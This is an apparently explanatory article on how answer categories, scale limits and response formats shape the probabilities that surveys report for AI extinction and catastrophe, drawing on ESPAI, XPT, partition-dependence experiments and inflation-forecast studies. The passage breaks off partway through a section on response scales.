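# How Answer Categories, Scale Limits and Response Formats Shape Stated Probabilities of Extreme AI Outcomes

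## What does a survey ask for when it asks for the probability of an AI catastrophe?

For about a decade, researchers have asked AI scientists, forecasters and members of the public how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction, kill a large part of humanity or transform the economy. People quote the answers as single percentages in headlines and in arguments about how fast companies should build AI. Each percentage comes from an *elicitation*, the procedure that turns a person's belief into a stated number. Psychologists have long known that details of this procedure can change the number, including how a question divides the possible outcomes, where the response scale ends, and whether people answer with a percentage, odds or a date. A difference between two stated probabilities is an *artifact* if such details produce it and the belief and the event are the same in both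 cases.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Three interviewers ask her about it.

- One asks for the probability, in percent, that this will happen. She writes 2.
- Another gives her five possible death tolls from AI by 2100 and has her divide 100 points among them: fewer than a thousand people, a thousand to a million, a million to 1% of humanity, 1% to 10%, and more than 10%. She gives 2 points to "more than 10%" and spreads 98 over the rest.
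- The last hands her a blank that reads "1 in ___". She writes 50.

Her answers agree, as they should, because all three interviewers asked about the same event, and 2%, 2 points in 100 and 1 in 50 are the same number. Real respondents are less consistent. Someone might answer 2% to the plain question, give the same event 12 points on the list (people tend to drift toward an equal split, which here would be 20 points each) and then write "1 in 10,000" in the blank. That person has given three different probabilities for one event, and a newspaper could report any of them.

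### Degrees of belief and the rules they obey

The number a person gives in a survey about AI catastrophe is a *subjective probability*, her degree of confidence that the event will happen, on a scale from 0 to 100%. It can't be calculated from past cases, as an insurer might calculate the chance of a house fire, because no AI catastrophe of this size has happened. The researcher above, whose probability is 2%, is as confident of the catastrophe as she would be of drawing the one red ball from a bag of fifty. Her 2% also means that she would consider 2 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens. For extinction, the ticket is only hypothetical, because no one would be left to collect.

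Two people can hold very different subjective probabilities without either making a logical error, but each person's own probabilities have to fit together, or *cohere*. Two rules of coherence matter most when judging survey answers.

If a set of outcomes covers every possibility and no two can happen together, their probabilities must sum to 100%. Someone who gives 30% to each of the five death tolls, and bets accordingly, would pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given toll occurs. All five tickets would cost $1.50 and exactly one would pay out, so this person would lose 50 cents whatever happened.

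An event also cannot be more probable than a wider event that includes it. If AI kills everyone by 2100, it has also killed more than a tenth of humanity by then, so the wider event must be at least as probable as extinction. Someone who prices the extinction ticket at 5 cents and the wider ticket at 3 cents would be willing to buy the extinction ticket and sell the wider one at those prices, and would lose at least 2 cents whatever happens.

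Coherence is a modest standard. A person can satisfy both rules and still be badly wrong about AI.

### Who has been asked

Three surveys supply most of the evidence on how these problems play out for AI.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 edition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Most questions in that edition called for a probability, a year or a choice from a multiple-choice scale, and each person saw only a random subset of the questions.

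The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts, only some of whom specialized in AI, and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions. Participants gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, debated them in teams and wrote out their reasons. According to Hadshar's account, written with the institute, the organizers used reciprocal scoring for the years after 2030, which meant rewarding people for predicting what the other participants would say.

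In June 2025 the same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with monthly rounds planned through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panelists forecast quantities and probabilities for years such as 2030 and 2040, mostly for outcomes that can be checked later.

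### Choices that change the event

"AI catastrophe" is too vague to have a probability, so question writers must define which outcomes count. The definitions differ between ESPAI and the XPT, and sometimes within one survey.

| Question | What has to happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, catastrophe | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 |
| XPT, extinction | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 | 2030, 2050, 2100 |
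| XPT survey after the tournament | Human extinction, not defined further, assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 2100, 2200 |
| ESPAI, broad wording | AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No date |
| ESPAI, loss-of-control wording | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | No date |
| ESPAI, dated wording | The same outcome as in the broad wording | Within 100 years |
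| ESPAI, list of outcomes | An "extremely bad" impact, such as extinction, assuming high-level machine intelligence | "In the long run" |

These are different events, so a careful person can reasonably give them different probabilities. "Extinction or disempowerment" includes extinction, so it must be at least as likely as extinction alone. Either disempowerment or the death of a tenth of humanity could coherently be judged more likely, because each can happen without the other. An AI-designed plague that killed a billion people and left the survivors in charge would count as a catastrophe in the XPT but not under the ESPAI wordings, while a bloodless and permanent takeover would count only in ESPAI.

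AI Impacts chose the broad phrase on purpose. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace explains that AI Impacts was interested in outcomes that amount to the end of humanity, whether or not everyone dies. Grace concedes that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's number stands for literal extinction. Journalists then narrowed the event. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls headlines about the chance that AI "could wipe out humanity", which is only part of what the question covered.

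Assumptions matter as much as definitions. In the survey after the XPT, participants had to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labor or that changes the world as profoundly. Write A for that arrival and E for extinction through AI by 2100. Then

P(E) = P(A) × P(E if A) + P(not A) × P(E if not A).

Someone who gives AGI by 2070 a 50% chance, extinction a 4% chance if it comes, and practically no chance if it does not, should answer 4% to the question with the assumption and 2% to the question without it. The gap between the answers is arithmetic. (The later survey also left out the cause. Read literally, its wording would count extinction by nuclear war.)

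The question also needs a time horizon, which is the part most easily left out. In September 2026 a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included the ten-year horizon, but the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* omitted it. A month later the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, wrote of about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, in a sentence that gives no date.

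The two estimates can be compatible despite the gap between them. If the risk were 10% in every decade, it would add up to 50% after about 66 years and 65% after a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all the danger fell in the first decade, the figure for the century would stay at 10%. The part-whole rule therefore sets only a minimum for the longer period. AI Impacts uses it this way, reasoning that the chance of a disaster ever happening must be at least as high as the chance people give to one within 100 years.

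### Choices that leave the event alone

Other choices do not change what has to happen in the world, and here a difference in answers is an artifact.

A question's *partition* is the set of mutually exclusive answers that together cover every possibility. The XPT organizers asked about each catastrophe separately, so the two possible answers were that it happens or that it does not. In the ESPAI question about long-run impact, respondents split 100% among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. A designer could also divide "AI kills more than a tenth of humanity" into engineered pandemics, war and everything else, and add up their probabilities. The total should equal the probability given for the undivided event.

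A scale's limits and spacing restrict which probabilities respondents can report. They can write 0.0001% in an open blank, but a slider that moves in whole percentages has no position between 0 and 1%. Boxes are coarser still. If the lowest box runs from 0 to 20%, a person who thinks the probability is 2% and a person who thinks it is one in a million tick the same box, and an analyst who codes each box by its midpoint records 10% for both. Some ESPAI questions offered verbal categories with ranges attached, such as "unlikely" for 10 to 40%. A logarithmic scale, with equal steps from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, gives small probabilities as much room as large ones.

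The response format is the kind of answer a person writes down, such as a percentage, odds, a word or a date. AI Impacts uses two formats to ask when AI will reach a milestone. In *fixed-years* questions, respondents say how likely the milestone is to be reached by given years. In *fixed-probabilities* questions, they give the year by which it has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. Both formats pair a year with a probability, so a person's answers to either should lie on the same curve. But someone who thinks a milestone will never be reached can write 0% in the fixed-years format and has no year to write in the fixed-probabilities format, where AI Impacts coded "never" as 100 million years.

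Examples and earlier questions also give respondents a context for their answers. In one follow-up to the XPT, the researchers told people about unlikely events unrelated to AI, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, before asking for probabilities in the form "1 in X". Answer options can also contain examples. The option "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" prompts a respondent to think of extinction when they might otherwise have pictured a lasting dictatorship.

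It is not always clear whether two questions differ only in wording or ask about different events. Some ESPAI respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than workers. Others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues say that a gap between the two forecasts would seem to be a framing effect insofar as the phrases refer to the same event, but it is debatable whether they do. The questions also differed in that only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only those asked about FAOL first worked through particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

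### What random assignment can show

A researcher can test for an artifact by writing two versions of a question and randomly assigning respondents to one of them. The two groups will then have the same mix of optimists and pessimists, apart from chance differences, which tend to shrink as the groups grow. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the question version caused the difference. AI Impacts did this in 2023 with the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, each of which went to a random half of the respondents.

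Comparing separate surveys is a poor way to measure the effect of response format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted ESPAI question to an audience at Harvard University and got much higher answers than AI Impacts had. It offered ranges to choose from, where AI Impacts had left a blank. But it also added a remark about "unimpeded" development, and it surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event rather than AI researchers, more than two years later. Any of these differences could have raised the numbers, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

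Random assignment removes differences between the groups of people answering, but the questions can still describe different events. ESPAI also assigned its three wordings on extinction and disempowerment at random, with about half the respondents getting the broad wording and a quarter getting each of the others. A lower answer to the dated wording would still be sensible, since "within 100 years" is a part of "ever". If everyone were coherent, a group asked about the narrower event could give a higher median than a group asked about the broader one only by chance, so a clearly higher median would have to be an artifact. When researchers change two things together, as with the lightning example and the "1 in X" blank, random assignment can show that the combination moved the answers but not which of the two changes did.

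When two versions of a question produce different answers, at least one set of answers is wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which is nearer the truth. Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether fixed-years or fixed-probabilities answers are more accurate, and they combine the two with equal weight. That is a reasonable compromise, but the combined answer would be accurate only if the two formats erred equally in opposite directions, and nobody has shown that they do.

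Stated probabilities of extinction can't be checked against a known outcome. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and a forecast that it won't happen by 2100 can't be confirmed until then. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later look at the XPT, found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so short-term track records give little help in choosing between answers.

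## Why does the way outcomes are divided change their probabilities?

When people spread probability over a list of outcomes, they give too little to whatever the list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this by asking students and garage mechanics why a car might fail to start. Engineers judge the safety of complex systems with fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree here had seven branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and said how many belonged to each branch.

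Students who saw the full tree put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism together. Other students saw a tree without those three branches. They should have put the missing cases under "all other problems", raising it from 8 to about 47, but it rose only to 14. They instead assigned most of the missing cases to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. The mechanics did better, but their catch-all branch still rose only about half as much as it should have. When Fischhoff and colleagues split single branches into pieces, people gave the pieces more total weight than the whole.

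### Support theory and unpacking

One explanation is that people forget. A student who doesn't see the word "ignition" may never think of ignition, so the catch-all branch gets no credit for it. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a more general account, *support theory*. In their view people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a *support* s(A), roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. A person who divides 100% among the outcomes on a list gives each outcome its share of the total support:

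stated probability of A = s(A) / (sum of the supports of all listed outcomes).

Supports don't have to add up the way probabilities do. Tversky and Koehler assumed that a broad outcome has at most as much support as its parts have together:

s(A or B) ≤ s(A) + s(B).

*Unpacking* means replacing a broad outcome with a list of its components, and under this assumption it can raise the total but never lower it. Suppose "a fault in the fuel or ignition system" has a support of 30 and everything else has 70, so a driver gives the fault a probability of 30%. If the list names the two systems separately, each might get a support of 20, because each name brings different memories to mind. The driver would then give the two faults a combined probability of 40/110, or 36%, for the same car.

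The effect can be strong enough to make a part look bigger than the whole. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) describes an experiment in which many people would pay more for insurance against hospital stays caused by "any disease or accident" than for insurance against stays for "any reason", even though the second policy also covers diseases and accidents. A few experiments have found that unpacking can have the opposite effect, with a broad outcome getting more probability than its parts together. The original version of support theory rules this out.

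### The pull toward equal shares

Forgetting can't fully explain the effect, because answers also change when people already know every possible outcome, such as the days of the week. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" and others for the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday". Apart from ties, these are the same event. The first wording tends to make people think of two possibilities, that Sunday will be hottest or that it won't, and an equal split gives Sunday 1/2. The second tends to make them think of seven possible days, and an equal split gives Sunday 1/7, or about 14%.

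Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in a chapter of *Experimental Business Research*, report that students at the University of Chicago gave a median of 30% with the two-way wording and 15% with the seven-way wording. Fox and his colleagues think that people start from equal probabilities for every outcome, which the researchers call the *ignorance prior*, and then adjust too little for what they know. The result is *partition dependence*, meaning that the probability people give an outcome changes when someone divides the possibilities differently.

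This may also explain why separate judgments add up to more than 100%. In a 1974 experiment, people who judged each outcome on a list tended to exceed that total when they weren't told their answers had to add up to 100%. Suleymanov suggests that they treated each outcome as one of two possibilities, that it happens or that it doesn't, which would pull each answer toward 50%.

Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the seven-way wording simply makes people give lower numbers by asking how likely it was that the warmest day would be a weekday. For this question, the seven-way split gives five days out of seven, or 71%, while the two-way split still gives 50%. As they predicted, the seven-way wording now produced the higher average answer, 72% compared with 61% for the two-way wording. However, the medians were almost equal, and only 42 people took part.

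Those details come from *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a registered replication by Ding and Feldman, which means that reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans, far more than in any of the originals. They gave every participant all the questions, whereas Fox and Rottenstreich had used a new group for each study.

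| Event | Equal split, two-way / many-way wording | Median in 2003 | Median in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 30% / 15% | 24% / 15% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 69% / 71% | 60% / 71% |
| An applicant gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 40% / 23% | 70% / 50% |
| A team wins a lacrosse scoring title | 50% / 14% | not reported | 20% / 15% |
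| IBM has the best day of 30 stocks | 50% / 3% | not reported (General Motors) | 10% / 5% |

The results for the weather and job questions clearly replicated. In the job question, participants learned that a company would make offers to 10 of 100 applicants and read part of a recommendation letter that called one applicant bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The result shows that the way outcomes are divided can affect stated probabilities even when people have some relevant information. The lacrosse result was weaker, since the difference was statistically significant in one test but not in another. For the stock question, chance alone could explain the difference.

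A choice study did not replicate. Fox and Rottenstreich had offered people either $10 for sure or $50 if General Motors rose more than the other 29 stocks in the Dow Jones index. In the original study, 23% took the bet with the two-way wording and 11% with the many-way wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Ding and Feldman call the replication overall "mostly successful". Espinosa (2025) agrees in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, an assessment that accompanies the peer reviews, but notes that the effects were weaker than in the originals. One reviewer saw the failure to replicate the betting result as a sign that stating a probability may differ from acting on one.

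The new design may explain some of the weakness. Ding and Feldman asked everyone for both the probability that each event would happen and the probability that it would not, which could have led even people given the many-way wording to think of two possibilities. When participants saw the stock question first, the averages were 22% and 14%, but the difference vanished when the question came later. Earlier questions may have interfered, but few people saw the stock question first, and Ding and Feldman concluded that order probably mattered very little. The choice study also lacked the chance of a real payout that Fox and Rottenstreich had offered.

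### Printed categories and expert judges

Surveys usually show respondents a printed list of categories. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, ran five studies of this situation. In one, they asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study how to elicit probabilities and use them in decisions, how many members the society would have in five years. Half the respondents assigned probabilities to five ranges that started with "400 or less", rose in steps of 200 and finished with everything above 1,000. The other half's five ranges also rose in steps of 200, but started with "1,000 or less" and finished with everything above 1,600.

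Memberships above 1,000 therefore took up one of the five ranges shown to the first group and four of the five shown to the second. The median probability that the society would have more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second. Moving the boundaries between ranges more than doubled the median, even among people who teach and practice probability assessment.

The way outcomes are divided has a larger effect when people know less about the subject. Fox and Clemen asked business students trained in probability where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. The students rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0. Each student saw a list of four ranges for each index. For one index, a single range covered all values up to 4,000, and for the other, three ranges covered those values. The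 median probability that the Jakarta index would close at or below 4,000 was 25% with one range and 75% with three, as though the typical student had given each of the four ranges the same probability. For the NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%.

The same students judged both indexes, which avoids comparing students who know the NASDAQ with others who may differ in many ways. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe another experiment that varied knowledge directly. People watched gray and black shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each kind had appeared. The estimates leaned toward 1/4 when people judged the four shapes and toward 1/2 when they judged the two colors. When the experimenters showed the shapes more slowly and more often, this bias shrank but did not disappear.

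Suleymanov also lists lawyers, doctors, professional forecasters and options traders among the groups that show partition dependence. The traders chose consistently when the experimenters told them the probabilities, but their choices depended on the partition when they had to judge the probabilities themselves. Skill with numbers evidently doesn't prevent partition dependence when people lack good information about the event.

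This evidence comes from judgments about stock indexes and flashing shapes, not AI, so applying it to AI is an inference. If the effect of knowledge carries over, an AI researcher should resist the pull better on questions about next year's benchmark scores than on questions about human extinction, because years of work in the field provide no cases of extinction to learn from.

### Forgotten causes, hints and uncertainty

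Other explanations for these results exist, and at least one is partly right for fault trees. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons why people underrate "all other problems". People may fail to recall the missing causes. They may be unsure what a category covers, and put a loose battery cable under "starting system" when the battery branch has been removed. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The experiment found evidence for forgetting and, to some extent, for unclear categories, but not for trust in the tree.

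To separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of the number of categories, Fox and Clemen asked people for the probability that a school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Listing the alternatives as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school" reminded people of the candidates but did not raise the probability. Giving each of those schools its own category raised the total significantly. Memory can't explain the difference, since respondents saw the same names either way. Unclear categories also can't explain the result for the Decision Analysis Society, because "more than 1,000 members" means the same thing to everyone.

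Respondents could also be drawing a sensible conclusion from the list. If a survey divides the range above 1,000 into four parts, they may think the designer knows that membership will end up there. Their beliefs would then have really changed, and the difference between the two groups would not strictly be an artifact. But in the stock-index study, the last digit of each student's telephone number decided which index went with which list. The students still leaned toward equal shares, even though they filled in the index names themselves and could see that the ranges contained no information about either market.

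A similar effect appears when people divide money. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that participants divided financial aid among families in six income ranges, after reading that the ranges were arbitrary and that they should feel free to leave any range with nothing. Families with incomes up to $75,000 received 96% of the aid when five of the six ranges covered those incomes, and 48% when only one did. Dividing aid differs from judging probabilities because it involves fairness, but the warning clearly did not remove the effect. In an ordinary survey, which gives no such warning, respondents may well also read meaning into the options, which would strengthen the effect.

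The remaining possible explanation, uncertainty, can't by itself account for one group answering 12% and the other 27%, because random assignment makes the groups equally unsure on average. Uncertainty does inflate answers to questions about unlikely events, because people who aren't sure hedge, and someone who believes 2% has far more room to err upward than downward. It also explains why people leave their answers near some default, but the partition determines what that default is.

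### Two formulas for the pull

Let q be a person's belief about an event, n the number of outcomes on the list, k the number of those outcomes that count as the event, and w a weight between 0 and 1. In the simplest model,

stated probability = w × (k/n) + (1 − w) × q.

We can model a stated probability as a weighted average of what a person believes and an even split across the listed outcomes, where w is the weight on the even split. If w is 0, people report what they believe, and if w is 1, they split evenly whatever they believe. Clemen and Ulu (2008) use a linear model of this kind in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. Their model combines the support for an event with a prior belief that all the listed outcomes are equally likely.

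Suppose w is 0.2 for the researcher who gives AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. (This value is illustrative, since the experiments above did not measure w for AI questions.) If she thinks of the event as one of two outcomes, happening or not happening, she will answer 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%. If she thinks of it as one of five outcomes, her answer will be 5.6%, and as one of ten, 3.6%. If the list divides the catastrophe into engineered pandemics, war and everything else, alongside four outcomes without a catastrophe, then three of the seven outcomes are catastrophic and her answers for those three will total 10.2%.

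Adding harmless outcomes to a list lowers the probability people give the catastrophe, and splitting the catastrophe into specific outcomes raises it. The plain yes-or-no question produces the highest answer. A single question with a blank is less neutral than it looks, because it prompts people to compare the probability with 50%.

Two versions of one question are enough to estimate w and the belief q, if the two groups have the same beliefs and their medians behave roughly like one person's answers. The decision analysts' 12% and 27% imply a w of 0.25 and a belief of about 9%. The students' answers imply a w of 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 1 for Jakarta. For the hottest Sunday, the medians imply a w of about 0.42 in 2003 and about 0.25 in the replication. The implied belief is about 15% both times, close to the 1 in 7 that someone without a weather forecast should give. These rough calculations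 show that a w of 0.2 is not an extreme choice and that no single w fits every topic.

Under the linear formula with w at 0.2, nobody could answer a yes-or-no question with less than 10%, even if they were certain that the event would not happen. But people do give lower answers. In the replication, at least half of those who got the two-way wording about IBM answered 10% or less.

Fox and Rottenstreich's own model avoids this floor because it works with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 2% corresponds to odds of 2 to 98. Here the pull acts on the logarithm of the odds:

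log(stated odds) = w × log(k/(n − k)) + (1 − w) × log(q/(1 − q)).

| Place of the event on the list | Equal split | Linear model | Log-odds model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 50% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| One of five | 20% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| One of ten | 10% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Three of seven | 43% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

*Answers of a person who believes 2%, with w = 0.2 in both models.*

A weight of 0.2 has a different effect in each formula. To turn 2% into 11.6% on a yes-or-no question, the log-odds model would need a w of about 0.48, but no choice of w makes the two models agree across the whole scale. Suppose someone believes the chance is one in a million. On a yes-or-no question with w at 0.2, the linear model gives an answer of 10%, and the log-odds model gives about 1 in 63,000. Under the linear model, an analyst could not tell this person from someone who believes the chance is 0.1%. Under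 the log-odds model, the answer is 16 times too high but still tiny. The choice of formula matters much less when the true belief is 20% or 30%.

### Recovering beliefs from coin tosses

These formulas are hard to test because researchers normally can't observe the underlying belief. Coin tosses are a useful exception because anyone can calculate the right answer. In an experiment by the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, participants gave probabilities for the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. They answered in four formats: the eleven possible numbers listed separately, the numbers in five groups, the numbers in three groups, and one number at a time against all the rest.

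Suleymanov fits these answers with a model in which a person wants to report something close to her belief but also prefers not to commit herself. Write b for her beliefs about the listed outcomes, u for the equal split and r for her report. She chooses the r that makes

λ × D(r, b) + (1 − λ) × D(r, u)

as small as possible, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The equal split has the highest *entropy*, or spread, of any set of probabilities on the list, so economists call this kind of pull entropy regularization. The best report has a simple form. She raises each belief to the power λ and rescales the results to total 100%:

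r(A) = b(A)^λ / (sum of b^λ over all listed outcomes).

At λ = 1 the person reports her beliefs, and at λ = 0 she splits probability evenly among the outcomes. With two outcomes, this is the same as the log-odds formula, with λ in place of 1 − w. It is also a special case of support theory, in which the support for an outcome is her belief in it raised to the power λ. With more than two outcomes, her answer for one also depends on how she divides her belief among the others.

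When Suleymanov assumed that people knew the true odds, a λ of about 0.69 gave the best overall fit for 308 students at Berkeley. For 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh, the best value was about 0.23, which implies answers much closer to an equal split. The same questions can produce very different distortions in different groups, so a λ measured in one survey may not apply to another.

The model can also recover beliefs without using the true odds. Each student had answered eleven questions that set one number of heads against all the rest. For any given λ, the formula can be run backward from each answer to a belief:

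b/(1 − b) = (r/(1 − r))^(1/λ).

The eleven beliefs must total 100%, and a λ of about 0.70 makes them do so for the students' average answers. The beliefs Suleymanov recovered this way are close to the true odds, except that the students overrated exactly five heads and the most extreme results. Psychologists had already documented both errors, so it is reassuring that they appear once the pull is removed. The pull was therefore not the only thing inflating the small probabilities. For example, the true chance of no heads in ten tosses is about 0.1%. With a λ of 0.70, the formula turns that into 0.8%, and overrating extreme results raises the answer further.

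Suleymanov then used the recovered beliefs to fit the other lists, and let λ differ from one list to the next.

| How the list divided 0 to 10 heads | Best λ with the true odds | Best λ with recovered beliefs | Typical error with the true odds, then with recovered beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven separate numbers | 0.82 | 0.91 | 3.1, then 1.4 points |
| 0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10 | 2.17 | 1.39 | 2.0, then 1.4 points |
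| 0–4, 5, 6–10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.4, then 0.3 points |

The recovered beliefs fit better every time, even though they came from different questions, which is good evidence that the method captures something real. The fit is not a pure prediction, however, because λ was chosen separately for each row to match the answers.

The differences between the rows make it hard to correct a survey with a single number. On the three-part list, the students gave close to a third to each part. On the five-part list, λ is above 1, which means they exaggerated the differences between the outcomes. Suleymanov's explanation is that they felt sure five heads was the most likely outcome on the five-part list but saw little difference between the options on the three-part list. That is plausible, but it came after the data. A model with a free λ for every list can fit many patterns of answers, including ones that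 make a part more probable than the whole. Before using the model on a list of AI outcomes, a researcher would need some way to estimate λ for that list, and there are no true odds to check the result against.

### Ranges and market prices

Someone torn between 1/2 and 1/7 could give a range instead, such as "between 14% and 50%". *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) describes two studies in which people without special training gave a lowest and a highest probability, and their answers still changed with the partition. When the wording suggested a different way of dividing the possibilities from the correct one, some people widened their ranges to cover both. An analyst can see from such a range that the respondent was in doubt, which a single percentage would hide.

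The way outcomes are divided also affects prices in prediction markets, where mistakes cost traders money. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the event's probability. If a badly drawn list pushes that price too high, a better-informed trader can profit by selling, which should bring it down. In a 2013 study summarized by The Journalist's Resource, Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Craig Fox and Thomas Langer looked for the effect in four sets of market data. In a laboratory market and a field experiment on basketball and World Cup football, dividing an outcome into separate contracts raised its total price. The researchers also found patterns that fit partition dependence in horse-race betting and in a market for economic statistics, but nobody assigned the categories there at random, so each result taken alone could have another explanation.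 The two experiments are stronger evidence, and they show that traders with money at stake did not fully remove the effect.

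## How do the ends and spacing of a response scale move answers?

The options on a form can change people's answers even about everyday behavior. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked 132 adults how much television they watched a day. Some chose from six options that ran from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours", and the rest from six that ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours". On the lower scale, 16.2% reported watching more than 2½ hours, compared with 37.5% on the higher scale.

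Both scales have a boundary at 2½ hours, so anyone who knew the answer could have given it on either. But few people keep count of their viewing, so most have to estimate, and they use the printed options as a guide. Later experiments found the same pattern for consumer spending and nightmares, and the effect tends to be stronger when the answer is hard to recall. Respondents can't recall the probability of human extinction and have to estimate it, so there is little reason to expect AI surveys to avoid the effect.

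### Information in the scale and position on it

One explanation is that respondents read the options as information about what is normal, with ordinary values in the middle and unusual ones at the ends. Schwarz and colleagues (1991) describe choosing an option as finding one's own place in a distribution. Someone who considers herself an average viewer ticks an option near the middle, about 1½ hours on one scale and about 3½ on the other. Similarly, extinction options that run from "below 0.001%" to "above 1%" suggest that informed people argue about very small probabilities, while options in steps of 20 percentage points suggest that they argue about much larger ones.

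Another explanation comes from *range-frequency theory*, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. It describes how people judge whether something is large or small compared with the other things they have in mind. The judgment J, from 0 for the bottom of the scale to 1 for the top, is a weighted average:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F.

R is the item's position between the lowest and highest values, and F is the share of the other items that rank below it. Suppose a survey describes five risks, with probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10%. The 4% risk lies a third of the way from 1% to 10%, so R is 0.33. Three of the four other risks rank below it, so F is 0.75. With w at 0.5, J is 0.54, and the risk seems moderate. If the largest risk is 100% instead of 10%, R drops to 0.03 and J to 0.39, and the same 4% seems rather low.

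A survey about AI reverses this process. The respondent starts with a feeling that the risk is fairly low and has to find a matching number. If "fairly low" means a fifth of the way up the scale, she answers 20% on a slider that ends at 100% and 2% on a slider that ends at 10%. The frequency part of the theory implies that people like to use all the categories about equally often, which resembles the pull toward equal shares.

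A later question with no scale can help distinguish these explanations. If people learned something from the earlier scale, it should still affect their answers, whereas the effect should disappear if they only placed a vague feeling between two ends.

### Inflation forecasts on thirteen scales

The closest experiment on probabilities is about inflation. Central banks ask households to divide 100% among ranges, or bins, of possible inflation over the next 12 months. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, randomly assigned about 1,300 Americans to 13 versions of this question in December 2021, when inflation was about 7%. The standard version, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has ten bins centered on zero. Eight cover −12% to 12% and are narrower near zero, while an open bin at each end covers everything beyond. The researchers moved every boundary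 up or down in four other versions.

| Boundaries moved by | Bins below zero | Mean forecast | Average probability of deflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 points | 9 of 10 | −0.3% | 36% |
| −4 points | 7 of 10 | 4.3% | 18% |
| Not moved | 5 of 10 | 5.6% | 9% |
| +4 points | 3 of 10 | 6.6% | 6% |
| +12 points | 1 of 10 | 8.2% | 3% |

The probability of deflation, meaning falling prices, was about twelve times as high on the lowest scale as on the highest. The probabilities of deflation are better evidence than the mean of −0.3%, because only the mean depends on an assumption about how wide the open bins were. On the lowest scale, a single open bin covered all inflation above zero, so a person who was sure of 7% could only report that inflation would be positive. The simpler of the two methods Becker and colleagues used to calculate means would have recorded this person at 4%.

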